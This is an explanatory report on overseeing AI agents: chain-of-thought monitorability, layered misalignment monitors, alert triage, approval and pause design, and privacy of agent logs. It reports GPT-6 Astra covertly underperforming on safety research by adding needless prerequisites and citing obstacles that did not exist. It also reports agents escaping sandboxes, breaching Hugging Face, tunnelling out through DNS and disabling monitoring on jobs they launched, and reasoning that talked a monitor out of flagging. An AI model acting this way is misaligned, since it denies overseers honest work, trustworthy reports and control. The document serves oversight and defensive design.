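The 25 experts whom the UK AI Security Institute interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about whether companies will switch to latent reasoning. The institute warns that if latent designs replace text, one of the strongest current sources of oversight will disappear. The depth of open models has grown slowly, which suggests that developers have made a lot of progress without latent designs. But that record is weak evidence of what a company would do if a latent design proved clearly better or cheaper, and open models may not reflect what the leading companies are testing.

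Experts disagree about whether monitoring and blocking actions would be enough to prevent harm, and the question matters more if reasoning becomes unreadable. These controls could work well for payments, which a bank can hold. They would work less well if an agent emailed the firm's confidential prices to a competitor, because nobody can undo that. And if an agent deliberately underperforms on safety research, there may be no single action to block. I think the answer depends on the task, and a firm could reasonably rely on action monitoring for payments but not for research. If action monitoring isn't enough, developers need stronger evidence before release that the model itself is safe.

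Taylor and colleagues identify more than twenty routes by which oversight could degrade, some of which bypass the chain of thought. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. Future agents might store their memories as lists of numbers instead of text. They might also keep updating their own weights between sessions, so an agent would differ slightly from the version tested a month earlier.

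The report's ratings of each route's likelihood and severity are judgements, and they cover only the period before AI systems fully automate AI research. Taylor and colleagues treat each route as uncertain, but conclude from all of them together that oversight will probably degrade unless developers intervene. They found that existing methods mostly work well on today's systems. But they also say that developers don't routinely track many of the properties oversight depends on, so some of the decline in oversight could go unnoticed.

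### GPT-6 Astra and what followed

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had low controllability, meaning they were poor at shaping their own reasoning text on request. This was reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning text will have difficulty keeping things out of that text.

The situation had worsened by September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported a decline in monitorability and found that the model had more control over its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

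In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This probably reflects a real improvement, but lower monitorability could produce the same result. If each model misbehaved 100 times, and monitors caught 90 cases from Sol but only 45 from Astra, Astra would also receive half as many flags.

The cause of the decline is disputed. The news site The Information reported that Astra used a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher and one of Sheffield's co-authors, said that if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). OpenAI disputed the story and, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, said it had not intended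 Astra to write out less of its reasoning.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues accept this figure but note that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models. They consider the cause unclear and say only that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Several experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might adopt looped designs and take them much further.

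Later evidence also mostly suggests that written reasoning may become less informative. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. In their November study, Pachocki and colleagues measured two proxies for monitorability: how well models reason without writing, and how well they control what they write. Some architectural changes improved reasoning without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over what models write. They call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the study, however, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in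 some tests.

The UK AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra monitor GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security exercise. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Studies in 2025 usually found the opposite, that monitors do best with the full trajectory. OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of cases nor an explanation, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI models to process raw reasoning, which limited its choice of monitor.

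### What preservation costs

The easiest protection is to remove the reasoning from each attempt before grading. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends a norm that companies avoid training reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal.

The drawback is that the developer gives up process supervision, a way of improving the model in which a grader checks the individual steps of its reasoning. The grader could reward the purchasing agent for correctly working out that the contract caps increases at 3%, and mark it down for a wrong step that happened to lead to an acceptable price. This could make the agent safer, but it would also teach the agent to write reasoning that pleases a grader. The Forum acknowledges that process supervision may improve safety while degrading monitorability, and that future research might show it to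 be the right choice anyway, which seems fair. A company that uses process supervision should measure both effects, because fewer visible mistakes in the reasoning could mean that the agent is making fewer mistakes or that it is leaving more of them out.

Some training on the text may even help. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning *R* reduces uncertainty about the output *O*:

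*I*(*R*; *O*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *R*).

Here *H* is uncertainty in bits. If an agent pays early half the time, a reader who hasn't seen its reasoning has one bit of uncertainty about the choice. Reasoning that always reveals the choice removes the whole bit, and boilerplate removes none. The method uses no monitor in training, so the model doesn't learn to fool one. It improved monitorability in three test models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one through compression and another through training against a monitor. However, the line "I'll pay now" fully reveals the choice without giving a reason for it, so reasoning can score high on this objective and still not show the firm the agent's motive.

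A deployer can instead choose a smaller model that reasons at greater length, and accept the monitorability tax that Guan and colleagues described. If the longer reasoning makes each step take 15 seconds instead of 10, a 2,000-step task takes 8.3 hours instead of 5.6. A firm might accept that delay for an agent that pays suppliers but not for one that sorts email. This option also depends on someone continuing to offer capable models that reason at length.

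Testing each release has been easier since April 2026, when Guan and colleagues published most of their test data and the code for the monitorability score. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to report such scores alongside their models and use them in design decisions, for example by rejecting a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. But a company can run the tests only after it has paid to train the model, so it will be reluctant to discard the model if the results are poor. Tests also become less useful as models get better at recognising them.

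Opaque serial depth avoids the first problem, because a company can calculate it from a model's design. Under Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), companies would publish independently verified reports of the rough range of depths across their general-purpose models. The reports would cover every such model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes, partly because a design is easier to abandon early. Companies would also share their evidence on monitorability, let outside experts check the unredacted results and run their own experiments, and publish a policy on how they trade monitorability against performance.

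Pachocki described depth as "within a factor of two" of GPT-4's, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders can't work out the actual depth from his statement. Redwood Research suggests stating depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated by the same method.

The main drawback for companies is giving up some intellectual property. To limit this, Redwood Research says that verifiers needn't see the architecture, and that interviews with employees, plus a way for employees to report false claims, could be enough. This makes the scheme more acceptable to companies but also more dependent on employees feeling free to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been raising concerns about monitorability, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. One of them said the company told him he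 was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, though he described that communication as his job. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, employees elsewhere may now be more hesitant to talk to a verifier.

A company that turns down a more capable design because it is harder to monitor may also lose customers to a competitor that adopts it. The Frontier Model Forum's norms don't remove this competitive pressure, since the phrase "all else equal" leaves each company to decide when other considerations matter more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, others might, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

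## From automated monitor to human decision

To catch misbehaviour by agents inside the company, OpenAI monitors their written reasoning together with internal activations, tool calls and network records. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four automated layers followed by human review. The early layers use few resources and examine a lot of traffic, while the later ones use more and examine only the cases that reach them.

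### The four layers

| Layer | What it examines | What happens to a suspicious case |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The numbers inside the model's network | Goes to layer 1, with a random 5% of the traffic the probes didn't flag |
| 1: model-based reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use | Goes to layer 2 |
| 2: investigating agent | The agent's whole history, plus the results of any code the investigator runs | Goes to layer 3, or straight to a person if the workload has no layer 3 |
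| 3: automated investigation | Network logs, system telemetry and past incidents | Goes to a person if the evidence holds up |

The layer 1 reviewer is a language model that looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. According to Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology site, it works from the same context the agent had when it acted. Layer 2 has two investigators. The security investigator looks for incidents somebody may have to stop, such as an agent escaping its sandbox (an isolated test environment). The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it does no immediate harm.

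Layer 3 runs only on sensitive workloads, such as evaluations, reinforcement learning and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It adds evidence from outside the conversation. For example, an agent's transcript might contain only the command "run the tests", while the network log records a connection to an unknown server.

Traffic from reinforcement learning runs for the most advanced models and from internal Codex use skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer. NDTV Profit, an Indian business news outlet, attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. Presumably they would flag so much of this traffic that screening it first would do little to reduce the reviewer's workload.

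OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most workloads of models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. Before OpenAI expanded coverage, its monitoring system was set up to cover only about 75% to 94% of the work that internal agents did with GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to a METR estimate that CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reported in October.

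### How an activation probe works

As a model processes a token, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, *x*. To build a probe, researchers collect such lists from texts they have already labelled, for example as honest or deceptive. They then fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the formula

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*))

gives a value near 1 for the deceptive examples and near 0 for the honest ones. The product *w*·*x* means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. Take a toy network with three numbers, *x* = (2, 0, 1), weights (1.5, −0.5, 1) and *b* = −3. The sum is 3 + 0 + 1 − 3 = 1, so *p* is about 0.73. A real probe does the same with thousands of numbers. It costs very little because the model has already computed the activations in the course of its work.

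The probe scores each token, and someone has to decide how to combine those scores into one for the whole text. Suppose one token in a thousand scores 0.99 and the rest score 0.01. The average is about 0.011, which looks harmless, but the maximum is 0.99. Taking the maximum catches brief signals but causes more false alarms on long texts.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) tests whether adding a prompt about the target property before reading the activations makes probes more accurate. The prompt helped most when there were few labelled examples or when the test data differed from the training data. The second case matters for agents because nobody has a large collection of real sabotage to train on.

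Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so this claim needs an outside check. A post on the forum LessWrong, *rogue ai agents is surface level monitoring enough*, fairly points out that finding a readable signal inside a model doesn't prove that it improves safety over watching behaviour. To settle that, a developer would have to report how many bad cases its probes caught that the reviewer missed in the same traffic.

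Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use probes that need little compute first and a language model second, according to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* (2026). Their systems were built to catch people misusing a model, for instance to make weapons or attack computers. They don't address the possibility that a model could learn to evade the probe during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still assessing whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends layer 1 the random 5% of unflagged traffic.

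### How fast the alert arrives

OpenAI expanded the system after an incident in July 2026, when its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI tested the new monitors by replaying the agents' recorded behaviour. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face in the real incident.

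A second case happened live in September, when a model in training used DNS queries, the lookups that turn web names into network addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, as reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

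All of these timings come from OpenAI, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay. The replay is also an easy test, because OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring after studying the incident being replayed. The September case is better evidence because the monitors caught something new, but one success doesn't show how many escapes they missed. OpenAI published no detection rates in its account.

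Half an hour is fast for a person, but an agent that takes 10 seconds a step completes 180 steps in that time. That delay is tolerable if the harm takes a day to build up, as it did in July. It would be too long to stop a purchasing agent from sending one bad payment.

The delay comes partly from OpenAI's choice to monitor asynchronously, so that the agent can keep working while the monitor runs. If a training attempt sets off the monitor, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the attempt in the training data, because penalizing or removing it could teach the model to hide misconduct from the monitor.

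### Ten bad sessions in 100,000

A monitor can be very accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day, and 10 of them contain serious misbehaviour. The monitor catches 95% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It raises about 1,010 alarms a day:

0.95 × 10 + 0.01 × 99,990 = 9.5 + 999.9.

Fewer than 10 of the alarms are real, so each has less than a 1% chance of being real. This is because the base rate, the share of all sessions that are bad, is so low that even 1% of the good sessions far outnumber the bad ones.

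Suppose a second monitor reads only the flagged sessions, catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly keeps 5% of the good ones. About 59 alarms remain, of which 8 or 9 are real. The second monitor is worse than the first on both measures, but it raises the share of real alarms from about 1% to about 15%.

Bayes' rule shows why:

odds after the alarm = odds before × (catch rate / false-alarm rate).

The odds that a random session is bad are about 1 to 10,000. The first monitor multiplies them by 95/1 = 95 and the second by 90/5 = 18. Together they multiply the odds by 1,710, which gives roughly 1 to 6. For half the alarms to be real, the monitors would have to multiply the odds by about 10,000.

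All this assumes that the two monitors' errors are independent. If the second monitor flags the same innocent sessions as the first, perhaps because both come from the same model family, it might keep all 1,000 false alarms. Monitors can also share blind spots, so that a bad session raises no alarm at any layer, and adding more layers of the same kind doesn't help.

The random sample is meant to catch what the first layer misses, but it adds a lot of work. Taking 5% of the roughly 99,000 unflagged sessions sends another 4,950 to the second layer. If that layer wrongly flags 5% of those too, it adds about 247 false alarms to the original 59. This makes a third layer very valuable. The last row of this table assumes an investigating agent keeps 95% of the bad sessions and 2% of the good ones.

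| Stage | Sessions read | Alarms raised | Real alarms | Human time at 10 minutes an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 100,000 | 1,010 | 9.5 | 168 hours |
| Second layer, flagged sessions only | 1,010 | 59 | 8.6 | 10 hours |
| Second layer, with the 5% sample | 5,960 | 306 | 8.6 | 51 hours |
| Investigating agent | 306 | 14 | 8.1 | 2.3 hours |

A person could handle 14 alarms a day, more than half of them real, but almost two of the ten bad sessions would not reach a human reviewer.

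The sample is useful mainly for finding new kinds of misbehaviour. If the probes always miss one kind that occurs ten times a day, and the second layer catches 90% of the cases it reads, a 5% sample has about a 96% chance of catching at least one case within a week. Anthropic reviews part of its traffic only by sampling, at a rate of 0.2%, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). At that rate, the first catch would take eight weeks on average. Incidents in Anthropic's own cybersecurity evaluations fell within that lightly sampled traffic.

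### One step or the whole trajectory

Monitors also differ in how much of an agent's work they evaluate at once. A step monitor checks a single action, sometimes with a little context, and can do so quickly enough to block it. A trajectory monitor evaluates the whole sequence of actions and can detect patterns that appear only across several steps.

Suppose the purchasing agent owes nothing to a supplier but sends it three payments of £8,000 on the same day. Each is below the agent's £10,000 limit, so a step monitor that checks amounts would pass all three. A trajectory monitor could add the payments together, get £24,000, and find no matching order.

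False alarms accumulate over many steps. To wrongly flag only 1% of honest 2,000-step sessions, a monitor that checks each step must raise no more than about one false alarm per 200,000 steps, assuming its errors are independent. Few useful monitors achieve that rate, so a step monitor that can interrupt the agent should probably check only for a short list of dangerous actions.

The 40 MB of records from a 2,000-step task is roughly 10 million tokens, which is too much for most models to read at once, so a trajectory monitor has to work in pieces. It can read the pieces in order and carry forward anything suspicious, or summarise them separately and then judge the summaries together. *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (Kale, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a hybrid of these sequential and hierarchical methods. The hybrid consistently beat the simpler arrangements and could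 let weaker models monitor stronger agents reliably. The agents in that August 2025 study were much weaker than today's.

By Wednesday, compaction had removed the instruction to pay only after delivery from the purchasing agent's context, so a reviewer that sees only what the agent saw would find a normal payment. This limited view is useful for judging whether the agent knowingly disobeyed, but it hides the fact that the agent broke the instruction. OpenAI's layer 2 investigator could find the instruction in the earlier transcripts, but it runs only if layer 1 flags something.

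For Codex and its most advanced training runs, OpenAI runs the layer 1 check at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work (compaction). Checking at compaction is sensible because the full history and the new summary both exist then, so a monitor could compare them to find instructions missing from the summary. The end of a turn is a less reliable trigger, since a single turn can last for hours. OpenAI is moving towards checking at least every 30 minutes.

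Some problems don't appear even in a complete trajectory. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an OpenAI report in which researchers noticed Astra adding unnecessary prerequisites, abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist during safety research. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the misalignment monitors didn't flag the behaviour.

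OpenAI confirmed the pattern by comparing matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items when the task was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities work. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Marcus Williams, quoted by thezvi, thinks a simpler explanation than sabotage is that the model finds such tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. Either way, any one session could pass for an ordinary failed attempt, and only the comparison across many sessions revealed the difference.

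### Testing the monitor

Google DeepMind proposes measuring a monitoring system by how much activity it covers, how well it detects problems and how quickly somebody responds. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) want independent evaluators to work inside a developer and check three similar claims: that monitors cover every internal deployment, that they would detect a rogue deployment, and that they can themselves be trusted. The last claim may not hold when a developer builds the monitors from its own models.

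Detection is the hardest of these to measure because nobody has a complete list of the misbehaviour that occurred. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on the related models Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that part of this advantage comes from instructions it had optimised for Sol.

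Such tests can overstate a monitor's reliability if the agents don't know they are being monitored. Kale and colleagues found that monitors were substantially less reliable when agents knew about the monitoring. Giving the monitor more information about the agent helped less than expected.

Extra evidence can also mislead a monitor. According to Diario TI, METR found that a monitor reviewing an incident with Anthropic's model Mythos 5 flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's chain of thought and about 50% when it couldn't. The agent's justifications had apparently persuaded the monitor. The UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra as a monitor suggested the same problem. A deployer could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate if either run raises an alarm. This would cost roughly twice as much and add false alarms, but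 a persuasive explanation could no longer suppress an alarm based on the actions alone.

Live monitoring has limits that better detection won't remove. In a post of 3 December 2026 on measuring alignment, OpenAI says that rare failures may take long observation to detect, and that findings from its researchers' work may not apply to other settings. The company searches for such failures with auditing agents, which alter tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. It can then check whether its safeguards would still detect and contain the misbehavior.

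### The person who gets the alert

In Kale and colleagues' experiment, people discussed an agent's behaviour with a monitor and then gave an updated judgement. Human attention helped most when people saw only the cases the monitor had already flagged, which raised the true positive rate by about 15% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This supports having people review only flagged cases instead of everything. But the reviewers judged recorded runs, so the result may not hold for an employee with a backlog of alerts.

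Cybersecurity has long had people in that position. Srikumar and Nguyen note that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of analysts report burnout. Critical alerts routinely get lost among the rest. This problem is known as alert fatigue. After a hundred false alarms, a reviewer expects the next one to be false too and, given the numbers above, is usually right.

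Even an accurate flag may concern something minor. A prototype monitor at Google DeepMind reviewed about a million tasks by programming agents, and the company says most flagged events reflected misunderstandings or an overeager agent, with no hostile intent. These cases should be fixed, but they aren't emergencies. One way to sort them is to have separate security and alignment investigators, as OpenAI does.

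False alarms already limit when OpenAI's staff get alerts. When paging is on, a high-priority alert usually reaches the security and training teams within 15 minutes. But Diario TI reports that alerts can page staff at any hour only if they come from the training of the most advanced models. Alerts from other traffic page staff during working hours, and paging is off for internal Codex use.

The replay is less reassuring because the July incident began in an evaluation, not in training. If an evaluation alert came at 18:00 on a Friday and nobody looked at it until 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours would pass, about twice the lead time in the replay. Some critical alerts can pause the affected work automatically, which would help. OpenAI is also developing a safeguard that pauses the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

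Slow human review has had consequences elsewhere. Diario TI, citing The Hacker News, reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July and that the company discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. METR's October review of Anthropic's safeguards also found that human review ran days behind.

OpenAI's staff give outside customers less help. A version of the system monitors external tool use by models above the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity, but it doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. It can pause a conversation, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. It covers tool-using requests made through OpenAI's Responses API, but not through the older Chat Completions API. The monitor may also have less context when a contract forbids OpenAI to keep the customer's data. A firm that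 builds its purchasing agent on such a model therefore needs someone on its own staff who receives the alerts and has the authority to stop a payment.

### Approval requests

A person can approve actions in advance instead of reviewing alerts afterwards. This is safer for a single large payment, but it works badly as a general method.

If 5% of the steps in a 2,000-step task require approval, the manager receives 100 requests. At two minutes per careful check, she spends more than three hours on approvals for each task. If only one request in a thousand should be refused, she will go through ten such tasks on average before she sees one. By then she has probably learned to click "approve" without reading, and the log will record these approvals as if she had checked each request.

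The obvious remedy is to request approval less often. The harness can allow harmless actions, such as reading a file, refuse forbidden ones, and request the manager's approval only for actions that are both consequential and hard to reverse. Reviewing three requests per task for two minutes each gives better protection than reviewing a hundred for two seconds each.

The content of the request also matters. Asking only "Approve payment of £8,160 to the supplier?" encourages approval. A better request would include the contract price, any change in the account number since the last order, and the warehouse's record that the goods haven't arrived. The harness should fetch these facts from the bank and the warehouse, because a request written by the agent would repeat any mistakes the agent has made.

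Some decisions also take expertise. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients. If a monitor flags a possible compliance violation, the reviewer has to decide whether the judgement was defensible or discriminatory. Even a reviewer who is good at sorting alerts needs to know the rules to do this.

OpenAI automates part of this work by requiring all internal Codex use to go through Auto-Review, a program that can block attempts to get around security measures. Automated review isn't subject to fatigue, but it can repeat the same mistake thousands of times, so a person should still check a sample of its approvals.

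### Block, pause or undo

After an alarm, a deployer can block the action, pause the agent, or let the agent continue and undo any damage later. The best choice depends on how likely the alarm is to be real, how disruptive a false alarm would be, and whether the harm is reversible.

Suppose a needless pause costs the firm £20 in delay. If *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, a pause is worthwhile when

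*p* × harm prevented > (1 − *p*) × £20.

After the first monitor in the earlier example, *p* is about 0.94%, so pausing makes sense only if it would prevent more than about £2,100 of harm on average. The second monitor raises *p* to about 14.6% and lowers the threshold to about £117, so the firm can justify pausing to prevent much smaller harms.

Blocking suits actions that are dangerous and recognisable before they happen, such as a payment to an unapproved account. The check has to be synchronous, meaning the agent waits until it finishes, so it has to be quick. OpenAI notes that blocking safeguards also limit what the company can learn about how a model would have acted without them. A developer studying a model might therefore let it continue in a sealed environment where it can't cause damage, whereas a bank has no reason to do so.

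A pause is better for ambiguous cases. It stops further harm while preserving the agent's history and files for the investigator. However, background jobs the agent has already launched will keep running unless the pause covers them too. A pause may also leave a task half done. If the agent has cancelled the old supplier but not yet ordered from the new one, pausing it overnight could stop a production line.

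Undoing an action requires preparation, such as keeping backups or using a bank that holds transfers for a day. It works for an edited file but not for a confidential email that has already been sent. It leaves the most time for thorough review, because the reviewer has until the end of the holding period. For the £8,160 payment, a 24-hour hold would probably help more than a faster monitor.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists monitoring as one of four protections, alongside training models to behave well, sandboxing and blocking safeguards. None of these makes the others unnecessary, but monitoring is the one that can still work when the developer failed to foresee what the agent would do.

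### What the computing costs

Having a second model read everything an agent writes is expensive. Anthropic's early "constitutional classifiers", which check for forbidden uses of its models, added 23% to the cost of running those models. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the company has cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and saving the costly analysis for the small share that looks risky.

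The same approach can work for agents, although the 1% may not carry over, because an investigation of a two-day task involves far more text than a check on a single answer. A rough estimate needs two assumptions. Say that a reviewer costs 20% as much per session as the agent it reviews, and an investigation costs twice as much as the session. The probes cost almost nothing. With the numbers from the earlier table, the added cost is

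(5,960 × 0.2 + 306 × 2) / 100,000 ≈ 1.8%.

Having the reviewer read every session would cost 20%, not counting investigations. About four-fifths of the 1.8% comes from the random 5% sample and its false alarms. A company under pressure to save money would therefore be tempted to cut the sample first, but it would then lose its best chance of noticing what the probes can't detect.

This saving doesn't apply to traffic that skips the probes, which at OpenAI includes the most advanced training runs and all internal Codex use. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what its system costs to run. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems (quoted by thezvi).

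### Monitoring that passes to everything an agent starts

A layered monitor protects only the work it is attached to. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened or switched off the monitoring on work they launched. This suggests that anyone who runs agents has to impose monitoring from outside the agent and ensure that everything the agent starts inherits it.

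The platform that runs the jobs should attach the monitor, and the agent should have no control over this. The agent's credentials shouldn't let it edit the monitor's settings, the list of people who receive alerts or the tests that check whether monitoring is on. A written instruction to leave the monitor alone isn't enough, because an agent can misread it, reinterpret it or lose it in a summary.

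An agent's sub-agents, scheduled scripts and new deployments should inherit no permissions beyond its own, and they should be monitored at least as closely as it is. If the purchasing agent's work goes through three layers of review, the nightly price-checking script it schedules should go through at least those three.

The platform could enforce monitoring by refusing to start any job without an approved monitor and pausing the job if the monitor stops sending a regular signal. But legitimate work would also stop whenever the monitor broke. A monitor that is down 0.1% of the time would halt everything for about 43 minutes a month. That seems acceptable for an agent that makes payments, though a hospital might want a person to take over when the monitor fails so that work can continue.

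OpenAI has updated Auto-Review to detect and block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. It also intends to require a monitoring safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for every category of workload, and to automatically terminate any workload that falls short.

Sub-agents can inherit the company's monitoring only within the company's own systems. The company can attach its monitor to the sub-agent that bargains with the supplier, but not to the supplier's agent. If the company's agent rents a server elsewhere and starts a job there, the company's platform can't block the job. The company can prevent this only by controlling what the agent can access and pay for, since any monitor on the rented server would depend on the server's owner agreeing to run it and share its records.

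## Access to the records: privacy, power and legal duties

Suppose the supplier's saleswoman, in her email asking for the 8% rise, apologises for replying late and mentions that she has been in hospital. The purchasing agent reads the email, the harness copies it into the log, and a monitor at the firm processes it, as perhaps does another at the model company. She never agreed to this and probably doesn't know that an agent read her message. Fuller records are more useful to investigators but expose more about people like her.

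### Who can read what

| Reader | In the example | What the records can show |
|---|---|---|
| User | The manager | Her instructions, the agent's reports and its approval requests |
| Employer | The firm | When she works, what she delegates, and how carefully she checks requests |
| Deployer | The firm, or a software company that runs the agent for it | Everything that goes into and out of the agent, including the saleswoman's email |
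| Model developer | The company that supplies the model | The text sent to the model and its raw reasoning, if the contract lets the company keep them |
| Service provider | The bank or the storage company | Payments or file openings and, over time, who the firm's suppliers are |
| Regulator | A financial or data-protection authority | Whatever the law lets it demand, perhaps from several companies at once |
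| Independent investigator | An outside researcher | Whatever the companies agree to show |

The same log entry can serve different purposes. If the log shows that the manager approved a hundred requests in two seconds each, the firm learns that its approval process doesn't work, but it also gains a record of her conduct that it could use against her at her next appraisal.

Companies have secrets to protect too. A software company that runs purchasing agents for a dozen firms can see that one firm pays £10.20 for a part and another pays £9.70, which would be very useful information for the supplier.

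### Privacy and power

Chan and colleagues argue that if agents take over a wide range of people's activities, information about the agents is also information about their users. Agents may even be easier to watch than people, because so much of their activity passes through the deployer. Ten years ago, someone reconstructing how a manager bargained would have needed her emails, her phone records and her memory, but if an agent bargains for her now, one log might be enough. A government or a deployer could use such logs for surveillance unrelated to safety.

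They have a similar worry about the companies that rent out computers. A handful of these companies dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. If the companies' security is lax, attackers could also steal the data they collect. These risks add to the problem that users might have to accept approved deployers' logging practices to reach useful services.

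They mainly propose collecting information in proportion to the activity's risk and giving business uses priority over personal ones. They also suggest more openness about government requests for data, and data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide who may use the records. A trust could work for the customers of a large consumer assistant, but it would do less for the saleswoman, who isn't a customer of the firm's agent and so might have nobody to represent her.

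Business customers have more bargaining power. By 2024, deployers were offering some of them services with no logging, a right to delete stored logs, and a promise not to train on their data. One such offer also let customers turn off safety filters, which shows that privacy can conflict directly with oversight.

### Technical protections and their limits

Chan and colleagues separate how much detail a reader sees from how many records the reader can open. A reader might see just totals, records without names, or records with names. The reader might be able to open everything, only the results of approved searches, or only particular records after giving a compelling reason. Chan and colleagues recommend the minimum access that serves a legitimate purpose, and suggest a third party could approve requests for named records.

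Totals are enough for some purposes. A regulator who wants to know how many agents' payments ended in dispute doesn't have to read any of them. Differential privacy protects such totals by adding random noise, so that a reader can learn very little about whether any one record is in the data. For any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one record, and any set *S* of possible published results,

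P(result from *D* is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(result from *D*′ is in *S*).

A smaller ε gives more privacy and more noise. For a simple count, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε. At ε = 0.5 this is about 2.8, so a true count of 120 disputes would usually be reported as a number within a few of 120. Privacy losses add up across totals, so ten such totals from the same records give an ε of 5 in the worst case, which raises the factor e^ε from about 1.6 to about 148. The regulator also cannot learn from any total who received the £8,160.

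Redaction keeps individual records but removes names and other personal details. It can miss some of them. If a typical task contains 200 personal details and a program removes 99% of them, two remain, or 20,000 a day for a company that runs 10,000 tasks a day. The remaining facts can also identify someone, since only one manager may have assigned an £8,160 purchase that week. But removing too much destroys evidence. If the program blanks out every account number, an investigator can't see that the supplier's number changed. It is better to give each number its own code and use that code wherever the number appears.

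Encryption with controlled release lets the firm keep the full text while making it hard to open. The firm encrypts the text and splits the key among, say, itself, its auditor and a lawyer for its staff, so that any two of them can unlock a record but none can do it alone. One standard method hides the key on a straight line. If the key is 7, the firm takes the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and gives the three holders the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, and with it the 7 where *x* is zero. One point alone is compatible with any key. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around.)

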